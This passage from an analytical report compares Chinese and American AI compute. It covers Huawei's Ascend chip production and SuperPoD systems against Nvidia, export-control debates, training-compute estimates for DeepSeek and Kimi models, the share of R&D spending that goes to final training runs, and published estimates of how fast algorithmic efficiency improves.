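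Epoch AI offers only a rough scenario for 2030. It assumes that by the end of that year China starts two million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, with eight times the 4-bit speed of the 950. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That would be a huge increase, but less than a fifth of the nearly 100 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

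These ratios look somewhat better for China for memory bandwidth, which matters mainly for inference. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would ship 1.4% of Nvidia's total bandwidth in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

The Council on Foreign Relations estimated Huawei's output more simply, by multiplying assumed numbers of chips by their TPP. In its median case, Huawei makes one million chips in 2026 and two million in 2027, and the high case doubles both figures. Huawei's output in 2026 is below 3% of Nvidia's in the median case and about 4% in the high case, close to Epoch AI's estimate. That percentage falls to 1% or 2% by 2027.

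Both studies leave out other chipmakers, which probably makes the gap between China and the US look smaller than it is. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that 300,000 chips from the Chinese company Cambricon would add 12% to the high estimate of Huawei's 2025 output, while Google's own AI chips would add 34% to Nvidia's output.

### Transistor density limits progress later

Transistors are the switches that perform a chip's calculations. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million of them on a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin fits about 224 million.

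SMIC is behind mainly because export controls keep it from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. These machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, use extreme ultraviolet light. SMIC's older machines use light with a much longer wavelength, so to print very fine patterns, it has to split a pattern into parts and print them one after another, in exact alignment. This takes longer and creates more chances for defects.

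Chips made this way are expensive and slow to produce. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that fewer than half of SMIC's dies from this class of process work, compared with 90% at TSMC. An Ascend chip takes about eight months to manufacture, while TSMC needs about three for similar processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase density by only 20% and doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

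Huawei can also use more silicon. From the 950 to the 970, it plans a fourfold increase in speed. If 1.2 of that comes from denser transistors, the remaining factor is

4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 3.3

The 950 has about 800 square millimetres of processor silicon in two dies. If Huawei relied only on adding silicon, the 970 would need about 2,700 square millimetres, more than three of the largest dies that manufacturers can print. Better circuit design or a higher clock speed could reduce that area.

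Larger dies are much harder to make without defects. If defects are spread evenly, the share of working dies is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone chips with an area of 137 square millimetres work, but only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies do. At the same defect rate, about 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies would work, and 35% of 400-square-millimetre ones. Those are the approximate sizes of the dies in the 910C and the 950, which probably explains why Huawei made its new chip smaller.

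Putting several small dies in one package avoids some of this loss. But the manufacturer then has to connect the dies to each other and to the memory, and a mistake at that stage can waste all the parts. Nvidia is using larger packages too. TSMC plans packages with 14 times the area of the largest possible die by 2028, although some of that space is for memory.

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack one layer of processor circuits on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Stacking nearly doubles the transistors that fit in a given area and shortens some of the connections between them. It could also let Huawei place memory directly above the processor, where data could enter across the whole surface. At present, data enters mainly through the processor's edges. If a die's length and width double, its area quadruples but its edges only double, so the arithmetic units outgrow the connections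 that supply them.

The first results come from a phone chip, for which Huawei reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre and either 41% less power or a 13% higher clock speed. Stacking is much harder for AI chips. In Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacks made from two phone dies would work, but only 1 to 2% of those made from two 800-square-millimetre dies. Testing dies before joining them would avoid much of this loss, but AI chips also produce hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about ten for a phone chip.

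Chinese companies have decades of experience in packaging chips, and export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond layers together. But Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend until 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman to stack circuits two years earlier, on a much denser TSMC process. Feynman could then have more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of chip area, compared with 137 million for an Ascend.

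### Linking thousands of weaker chips

Huawei accepts that its individual chips will remain weaker. Xu said that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time" and that Huawei would compensate by linking chips into larger systems. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs with high-speed links, while Nvidia's current systems connect 72 chips.

Together, the Huawei chips perform about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with about 180,000 trillion for Nvidia's GB200 system. Huawei therefore gets 1.7 times the speed from 5.3 times as many chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's system uses nearly four times as much power, so it uses more than twice as much electricity per operation. The extra power use raises running costs, but it may matter less in China than elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations, which strongly supports export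 controls, accepts that China equals or surpasses the United States in electricity generation.

The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can connect up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs. Xu claimed it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's Rubin system. That is roughly accurate, but the SuperPoD fills 160 cabinets spread over 1,000 square metres, while the Nvidia system is a single rack. Seven of those racks would have a higher peak 8-bit speed than the entire SuperPoD.

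Large systems help when chips need to share data often. According to Huawei, communication takes more than 40% of training time in large clusters made from ordinary servers. In the company's simulation of 100,000 chips, grouping them into SuperPoDs of about 4,000 instead of servers of eight raised the share of peak speed the chips actually used by a factor of 2.75. This result was simulated rather than measured on real hardware, and Huawei has an obvious interest in it.

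Some pairs of chips in a SuperPoD also communicate better than others. In one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, all the chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot provide this across a SuperPoD's 8,192 chips. It connects 64 chips in a rack, joins 16 racks into a group of 1,024 and links eight groups. Data for a distant chip must pass through shared connections, which can become congested.

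The advertised link speed of 2,000 GB/s is the rate at which a chip can exchange data with the network, but the rate between two distant chips may be much lower. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how the network performs under load.

Mixture-of-experts models can make good use of such a system. An operator can spread the experts over more chips, so each chip stores fewer of them and has more memory left for conversations. The chips exchange data frequently but often in tiny amounts, so low latency matters more than very high bandwidth. Software still has to keep most of the traffic between nearby chips.

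### Have developers trained large models on Chinese chips?

The leading Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips for training, and software is a major reason. Developers have used Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, for almost two decades, and most AI tools work well with it. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is newer, and developers often complain of crashes and poor documentation. Clubic's *Huawei dévoile ses nouvelles puces IA et accélère son offensive contre NVIDIA* reports that Huawei counts about 5,200 active developers a month.

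In the best-known failure, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Large training runs are a hard test for chips because thousands of them must work together for weeks, and a single fault can stop them all.

Other attempts succeeded. In January 2024, the Chinese company iFlytek released Spark 3.5, reportedly the first large language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a paper by Huawei's own researchers, describes a larger run that trained a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, on about 6,000 Ascends. The chips did useful arithmetic at 30% of their peak speed, compared with 43.7% for DeepSeek's H800s, although DeepSeek's figure benefits from 8-bit arithmetic.

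These results show that Ascends can train large models, but less efficiently and with more engineering work. Blablová and Rahman found that all the runs Huawei had disclosed by mid-2025 used several thousand chips, far fewer than the largest American runs. By September 2026 Huawei claimed that developers had trained more than 40 models from scratch on its platform, but that total doesn't measure the models' size or quality.

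Traces in DeepSeek-V4's parameters suggest that at least the start of its training used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, although DeepSeek adapted the model to run on Huawei's Ascends and gave Huawei early access. SuperPoDs built from the 950DT, Huawei's newest chip for training, were still being tested for that use in early December 2026, according to UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026).

Huawei is much more competitive in inference. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that DeepSeek's engineers made a 950DT generate text 2.75 times as fast, at about 6,800 tokens per second, by rewriting much of the software and spreading the model's experts over 64 chips instead of 32. At a similar response speed, the 950DT now has about 30% of the output throughput of Nvidia's GB200, and processes prompts about a third as fast.

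The 950DT has about a fifth of the GB200's 8-bit arithmetic speed but half its memory bandwidth, so it performs better in practice than its arithmetic speed alone would imply. The figures come from DeepSeek and cover one model, which its engineers adapted to the chip. Still, they are evidence that measuring Huawei's chips in H100-equivalents understates what they can contribute to inference.

DeepSeek seems convinced by Huawei's chips. It plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), they equal about 81,000 H100s. The 160,000 chips are half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

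### Does withholding American chips speed up Chinese substitutes?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that export controls make Huawei a stronger competitor over time. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money for research and factories. These customers also find faults in Huawei's software and write new programs for it. In his view, the United States loses both sales and influence. In May 2026 Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero and that American policy had "already largely backfired", Tom's Hardware reported.

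The argument has had support in Washington, where the Trump administration approved H200 sales partly because it feared Huawei was becoming a viable competitor, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that denying China American chips will push it to develop its own more effectively.

Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. DeepSeek has published the software it uses to run models on Huawei's Ascend chips, which should make it easier for others to switch to them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new American limits on remote access would hurt Chinese AI in the short term but speed up domestic alternatives, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*.

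But Huawei already had more orders than it could fill when the November 2026 rule increased demand further. UDN reports that companies that recently switched to the 950DT may have to wait about a year, until the second half of 2027. Huawei cannot quickly increase production to meet the extra demand because Chinese memory makers and SMIC are short of capacity. Those shortages come mainly from controls on HBM and manufacturing equipment, which would remain in force even if Nvidia could sell freely.

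Demand can matter more over several years, because revenue and guaranteed orders help pay for new factories. But it is hard to know how much of that investment depends on American chip restrictions. The Chinese government identified hardware as a weakness in its 2017 AI plan, five years before the first chip rule. It subsidises SMIC heavily and kept most of the licensed H200s out of the country. If Beijing intends to reserve part of the market for Huawei anyway, allowing American chip sales will reduce demand for Chinese chips less than Huang suggested.

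The substitution argument is stronger for software. Chinese developers with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips would have had less reason to spend months adapting their models to Ascends. Epoch AI doubts that Huawei can catch up, but thinks that developers' cooperation with the company could eventually make CANN competitive. Better software can be copied to every Ascend at little cost, whereas each additional chip needs more silicon and memory.

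ITIF's *Export controls chip away US AI leadership* (2025) opposes the chip restrictions, arguing that they are hastening China's rise, but supports restrictions on advanced lithography equipment, which it calls "a significant chokepoint in the near term". A government could follow both recommendations by selling China finished chips while restricting sales of the equipment used to make them.

The main objection to that policy is the computing power it would give China immediately. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce itself in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI estimated that they would have amounted to more than three times Huawei's 2026 output. Any slowdown in Huawei's progress would come later and is much harder to estimate.

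## How much compute does a frontier model need?

Three million H200s would have greatly increased China's computing power, but a company needs only a small part of such a supply to train one model. The compute required depends on the model's size and the amount of training text. Developers of open-weight models often publish both numbers, so outsiders can estimate the compute, but the leading American companies usually publish neither.

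### Estimating training compute

A simple rule gives the approximate compute of a training run:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The factor of six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes two, and the backward pass takes about four more because the chips have to calculate both how the parameter should change and what error to pass back to the previous layer.

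In a mixture-of-experts model, N leaves out the experts that a token does not visit. For DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the rule gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or 3.3 trillion trillion operations. DeepSeek reported that this took 2.664 million H800-hours, which is 9.59 billion seconds of chip time. Each chip therefore performed about 343 trillion useful operations per second, or 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak of 989.5 trillion. Engineers call this percentage the utilisation.

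DeepSeek's engineers measured a slightly higher utilisation, 38.9%, on their stricter count. Most of the difference probably comes from attention, which involves arithmetic that the number of parameters does not capture. Because the rule ignores this arithmetic, its total is somewhat too low, especially for models that train on very long texts. The rule also covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text.

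### Chinese and American training runs

DeepSeek's newer models show how much training compute depends on N, the number of parameters used for each token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the compute of V3. The smaller V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters for each token and trained on 32 trillion tokens, which gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a quarter less than V3, although V4-Flash trained on more than twice as much text.

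Nobody outside Moonshot can do the same calculation for Kimi K3. According to 华尔街见闻's Chinese-language article *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, the model uses 104.2 billion of its 2.78 trillion parameters per token, but the company has not disclosed the number of training tokens, the number or type of chips, or the chip-hours. Each trillion training tokens would have taken 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained the previous generation on 15.5 trillion tokens. With that many tokens, K3 would have needed about as much compute as V4-Pro, and with V4-Pro's 33 trillion, about twice as much.

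The Blackwell counts that DePue's group derived from model parameters fit this range. They imply 1.5 times as many chips for K3 as for V4-Pro, which would mean about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the two runs were equally long and efficient. This is weak confirmation because the counts are uncertain. The Chinese article, published in July, also assumed that Moonshot had no large supply of GB200 systems, but the traces in K3's parameters match the GB200 or GB300.

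| Model | Release | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
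| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104.2 billion | undisclosed | 1.0 to 2.1 × 10²⁵, for 15.5 to 33 trillion tokens |

Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. These estimates include the stages after pretraining, so they are not strictly comparable with the table. V4-Pro's pretraining took about half as much compute as GPT-4's training and a fiftieth as much as Grok 4's. V4-Pro is still a far better model than GPT-4, which is three years older, because developers now get much more capability from each operation.

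A new American model does not always use more compute in its final training run than the one before it. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, and suggests that market pressure discouraged a longer run. But OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. It also expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute in its final run than GPT-4.5 did.

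Estimates for the newest American models are much less reliable. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that the largest language-model training runs were growing four- to fivefold a year, but noted that data on closed models was limited after early 2025. At that rate, training runs that matched Grok 4's in July 2025 would reach 3.6 to 4.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. GPT-5 is a good reason to doubt that every leading developer has kept to this trend.

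### How long would such runs take?

The time for a run is the total compute divided by the speed at which the cluster does useful work:

time = C ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, at 35% utilisation. An H200 has the same 16-bit peak as an H800, so 100,000 of them need

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 989.5 trillion × 0.35) ≈ 14.4 million seconds

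or 167 days. The same number of H20s, at 148 trillion operations per second each, would need about three years. The next table compares this run with one the size of V4-Pro's. It uses 16-bit speeds and assumes 35% utilisation throughout.

| Hardware | Run of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP (V4-Pro) | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s, the threshold in the November 2026 remote-access rule | 14 months | 60 years |
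| 2,048 H800s, the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3 | 158 days | 22 years |
| 10,000 H200s | 32 days | 4.6 years |
| 100,000 H20s | 22 days | 3.1 years |
| 36,000 B300s | 4 days | 204 days |
| 100,000 H200s | 3 days | 167 days |
| Huawei's entire 2026 output, 880,000 H100-equivalents | 9 hours | 19 days |

Training time depends heavily on utilisation. Epoch AI's researchers usually assume 15 to 35% for pretraining on H800s, so DeepSeek's result is at the top of their range. At 15%, the 100,000 H200s would take 390 days instead of 167.

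The result for Huawei is theoretical, because the company makes its chips over a whole year and sells them to many customers, and no network connects them all. By Epoch AI's count, half of them are 950PRs, whose slow memory makes them poorly suited to training. Without those, and at the 30% utilisation that Huawei's researchers achieved with a large model, the run would take about 40 days. Even on these assumptions, China has easily enough domestic hardware for one run of this size.

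No Chinese developer has comparable hardware to itself. Several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000 H200s by November 2026. With that many chips, training a model like V4-Pro would take a month, but a run the size of Grok 4's would take more than four years. ByteDance uses 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia, which could complete the larger run in under seven months if they were B300s in a single cluster.

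American developers have far more chips each. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five of them used at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents:

- OpenAI: 1.74 million
- Google DeepMind: 1.58 million
- Anthropic: 1.19 million
- Meta's AI laboratory: 1.0 million
- xAI, now part of SpaceX: 615,000

The ranges are wide, particularly for Google DeepMind, which could have had between 1 and 2.5 million. But by the central estimates, four American developers each used more computing power at the end of 2025 than Huawei will produce for all its customers in 2026. OpenAI's total had grown about seventeenfold in two years.

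A large company cannot devote all its chips to leading models. According to Epoch AI, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but about half of its machine-learning capacity went to its cloud business. Third parties estimated that in mid-2025 Meta split its capacity about evenly between leading models and recommender systems. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have similar businesses, so estimates of their total chips would greatly overstate what their model developers can use.

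How much compute a developer gets also depends on how much it can spend. At a rental price of $2 per H100-hour, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $800 million. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), one of China's leading developers, spent $216 million on compute for all its research and development in the year to June 2025.

### Why the final run is a small part of the bill

Before training a model for release, developers train many smaller models to test ideas about design, data and training methods. They also use existing models to write training data, and they train some large models they never release. A company with only enough compute for the final run would have to guess which methods work at full scale.

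OpenAI's accounts for 2024 give the best-known breakdown of compute spending. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, lists $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. It puts total spending on research and development at about $5 billion, more than the $4 billion for training and research compute combined, probably because OpenAI spread the cost of research compute over several years in its accounts. About $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. By these figures, final runs accounted for about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending, inference for 26%, and experiments and other development for the remaining two-thirds.

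Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI was unusual. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the training compute of each model the companies released, converted it into H800-hours and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per hour. They compared each company's spending with the models it released about three months later, since companies pay for training before they release a model.

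| Company | Period | Compute spending on research and development | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is very uncertain because much of it comes from a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the video models, the share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research on those models. Z.ai's total leaves out chips the company owns.

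The shares also measure spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations. Chips sit idle during experiments while researchers fix errors or wait between tests, whereas engineers tune a final run to keep chips busy. Even so, at all three companies, at least three-quarters of the spending on development compute went to work other than final runs.

At $2 per chip-hour, Z.ai's budget would cover renting about 12,000 H800s for a year, and MiniMax's about 8,000. Either number of chips could in principle complete a training run the size of V4-Pro's in about a month. But a company that uses only an eighth of its development compute on final runs, as Z.ai did, needs about eight times as much compute as those runs alone require.

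Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between development and inference in 2025. Half of its year-end fleet was about 870,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 19 days, or 19 such runs in a year. OpenAI releases far fewer new large models a year than that.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers

The cost of DeepSeek-V3 became famous because it seemed to show that a leading model needed hardly any compute. DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying the H800-hours of the official training run by an assumed rental price:

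2.788 million hours × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

The total consists of 2.664 million hours of pretraining, 119,000 hours to prepare the model for longer texts and 5,000 hours of further training. It excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, training methods and data, according to DeepSeek's technical report. A rental price for chips also excludes salaries and the cost of serving users.

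It also understates what a company must spend up front. Nvidia reportedly asked Chinese customers for $27,000 per H200. At that price, 2,048 chips would cost $55 million, not including servers, networking and buildings. A company can avoid that expense only by renting chips that someone else has bought.

DeepSeek has not published its spending on experiments. If final runs made up the same share of its development spending as at the three companies above, about 10% to 23%, a $5.6 million final run would imply $25 million to $58 million in total. This is only an illustration, because those shares cover every model a company released in a year and DeepSeek may have worked differently.

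The $5.6 million covers one training run, so OpenAI's $500 million for final runs in 2024 is a better comparison than the billions that American companies spend on their entire AI businesses. The difference is still large, though OpenAI's figure covers several models. V3's estimated compute also supports a large difference. At 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it is about a sixth of what Epoch AI attributes to GPT-4, and DeepSeek published enough detail for others to check the arithmetic. The $5.6 million is credible as the price of a training run, but it is a poor guide to how many chips a company needs before such a run can succeed.

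### Reinforcement learning and research agents

V3's 5,000 hours of further training were less than 0.2% of the total. Newer models rely much more on this stage, particularly on reinforcement learning.

For V4, DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding and the use of software tools. Where no simple test could mark an answer, the model assessed it in writing against a list of criteria, which took more inference. DeepSeek then combined the specialists' skills in a single model, which wrote its own answers while the specialists supplied the probabilities they would have given to each possible next token.

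Reinforcement learning raises the training rule from six operations per parameter for each token to eight, because the model also has to generate the token, which takes two. The bigger difference is lower utilisation, because memory speed limits how fast a model can generate tokens. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. They don't explain the discrepancy, but both ranges are well below what they assume for pretraining.

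Kimi K3 gives some idea of the scale. Moonshot trained it to carry out long tasks inside 51 million sandboxes, small isolated virtual computers where a model can run programs safely, according to the newsletter article *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Suppose that each sandbox hosted one attempt of 50,000 tokens. The compute would then be

8 × 104.2 billion × 51 million × 50,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

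This is 10 to 22% of the estimate for K3's pretraining. If reinforcement learning ran at 10% utilisation and pretraining at 35%, reinforcement learning would take between a third and three-quarters as much chip time as pretraining. Moonshot has not published the length of the attempts, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower. But reinforcement learning can occupy a large part of a developer's chips even when it accounts for a small share of the arithmetic.

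Developers can also improve results after training by letting the model write more before it answers. DeepSeek's V4-Pro performs about 98 billion operations for each token. A direct reply of 500 tokens takes about 49 trillion operations, and one with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as many. DeepSeek offers three levels of effort and trained the model with different limits on reasoning length for each.

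Extra reasoning can partly replace a larger model. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the smaller V4-Flash matches V4-Pro on some reasoning tests when it is allowed to reason at greater length. Flash can generate nearly four tokens with the computation Pro needs for one. But Flash still does worse on factual knowledge, which depends more on model size, and on the hardest multi-step tasks.

A research agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running programs, searching for information and reacting to the results. Kimi's announcement of K3 describes one agent that reproduced a set of astrophysics results in about two hours, work that would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. The agent read more than 20 papers and wrote over 3,000 lines of code. In another case, K3 made more than 2,800 web searches and page downloads to build a website about the chip industry. Moonshot chose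 these examples to advertise the model, so they may not represent its usual performance.

Agents also create new demand for compute inside the companies that develop them. Moonshot reports that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Faster kernels let the same chips do more training, so an agent that improves them can save at least as much compute as it uses. A company with more chips can run more agents on this work, as well as more experiments.

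### Serving users

A model is pretrained once, but the compute used for inference keeps growing as people use it. Serving a token takes about 2N operations and training on one takes about 6N, so inference overtakes pretraining once users have sent and received three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. For V4-Pro, that is 99 trillion tokens. A service handling a trillion tokens a day would reach that in just over three months.

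In practice this could happen earlier or later. Chips achieve lower utilisation in inference, so the date comes earlier when measured in chip time. But operators can delay it by storing and reusing the results of text they have already processed, such as a long program that a user asks about repeatedly. Kimi reports that it can reuse stored results for more than 90% of the input in coding work.

Inference grew from about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to between 40% and half of its compute in 2025. Epoch AI used 40% in an analysis of OpenAI's profits, and its later estimate of chip use gives half. The profit analysis also estimates that inference cost $4 billion while GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model, eight times what OpenAI spent on all its final training runs in 2024.

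Large models also need many chips to host. K3's 2.78 trillion parameters occupy about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, which is more than 17 H100s can hold, and users' conversations take up additional memory. Moonshot recommends running the model on systems that link at least 64 chips. Nvidia's 72-chip racks and Huawei's SuperPoDs meet that recommendation, but an ordinary eight-chip server doesn't.

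Chinese developers have responded to this cost in different ways. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter commentary, DeepSeek keeps trying to reduce the number of parameters used per token, while Moonshot chose to use more than twice as many as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. DeepSeek's approach makes each token cheaper to serve. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, and 10% of the memory for the conversation.

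Moonshot appears to have run short of chips for its users. The newsletter reports that Kimi stopped accepting new subscriptions for a time because it lacked compute. In a statement published in 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日*, Moonshot wrote that it had built K3 with computing power that was "not plentiful" (并不宽裕). Moonshot has an interest in stressing scarcity, which makes its engineering look more impressive. The pause in subscriptions is more convincing evidence, because turning away paying customers loses revenue.

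Moonshot also published software that makes K3's attention method process prompts about twice as fast on Nvidia's H20. This suggests the company expects K3 to run on H20s, which perform worst on long prompts.

DeepSeek's largest known chip order points to the same need. It plans to run its models on 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, which together have about 40 times the peak arithmetic throughput of the cluster that trained V3. DeepSeek could have pretrained V4-Pro on a small fraction of that capacity.

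## How fast is the compute needed for a given result falling?

Better methods let DeepSeek surpass GPT-4 with about half the compute. Most researchers agree that the compute needed for a given result falls several-fold every year. Their estimates range from about threefold to 60-fold a year, partly because the data are poor and partly because the researchers measure different things.

### What algorithmic efficiency means

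Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers find a way to reach the same result with less compute. Suppose a developer needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain test score in 2025, and a better method needs only 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026. Efficiency has improved by a factor of five. If the developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP again with the better method, it gets a model that would have taken 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old method, and that larger number is the model's effective compute.

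If the developer also triples its physical compute, its effective compute rises to 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 15 times the original amount. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines better chips, higher spending on chips and better algorithms in this way, and estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, a figure it describes as conservative.

The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading because the usual measurements also include improvements in training data, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" instead.

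### How researchers estimate the rate

Nobody knows how well the methods of 2020 would have worked with the budgets of 2026, so researchers have to infer efficiency from the models that developers actually trained. The historical baseline comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted standard texts, such as Wikipedia articles. Their starting point was a scaling law, a formula that relates prediction error L to the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

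L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. To capture progress, the researchers let parameters and data count for more each year:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. They put these effective quantities into the scaling law and fitted a, b and the other constants to the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a fixed error falls by a factor of e^(a + b) each year.

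"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a fall by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to three. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to a yearly fall by a factor of between 6.3 and 1.8.

The true uncertainty is larger. Compute budgets grew steadily over the same years, so it is hard to separate the effect of a later date from that of a bigger budget. The formula also assumes all developers are equally skilled at any given time. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could badly distort the result in either direction. With updated data, the interval widens to 1.5 to 64 times a year. The estimate also covers only pretraining.

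Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to include newer models. Most tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so the researchers combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in each generation shared a training method. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of

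e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, which is based on only 12 models. The first two Llama generations imply annual gains of five and four times, but Llama 3.1 implies 20 times. If extra compute adds little capability, as the Llama 3.1 models suggest, better software must account for more of the observed progress. The full range is 1 to 50 times a year. By the central estimate, better software accounts for just over half of the yearly improvement in leading models.

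The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, takes a simpler approach in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It set a series of score levels on a combined index of ten tests. For each level, it drew a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had. The median line implies that the compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold a year. An average that gives more weight to levels with better data implies 57-fold, which MIRI rounds to 60.

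Estimates for individual capability levels ranged from a twofold to a 30,000-fold fall per year, which shows how much a trend line can depend on two or three models. MIRI considered other evidence and made a best guess of 20-fold per year, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 200.

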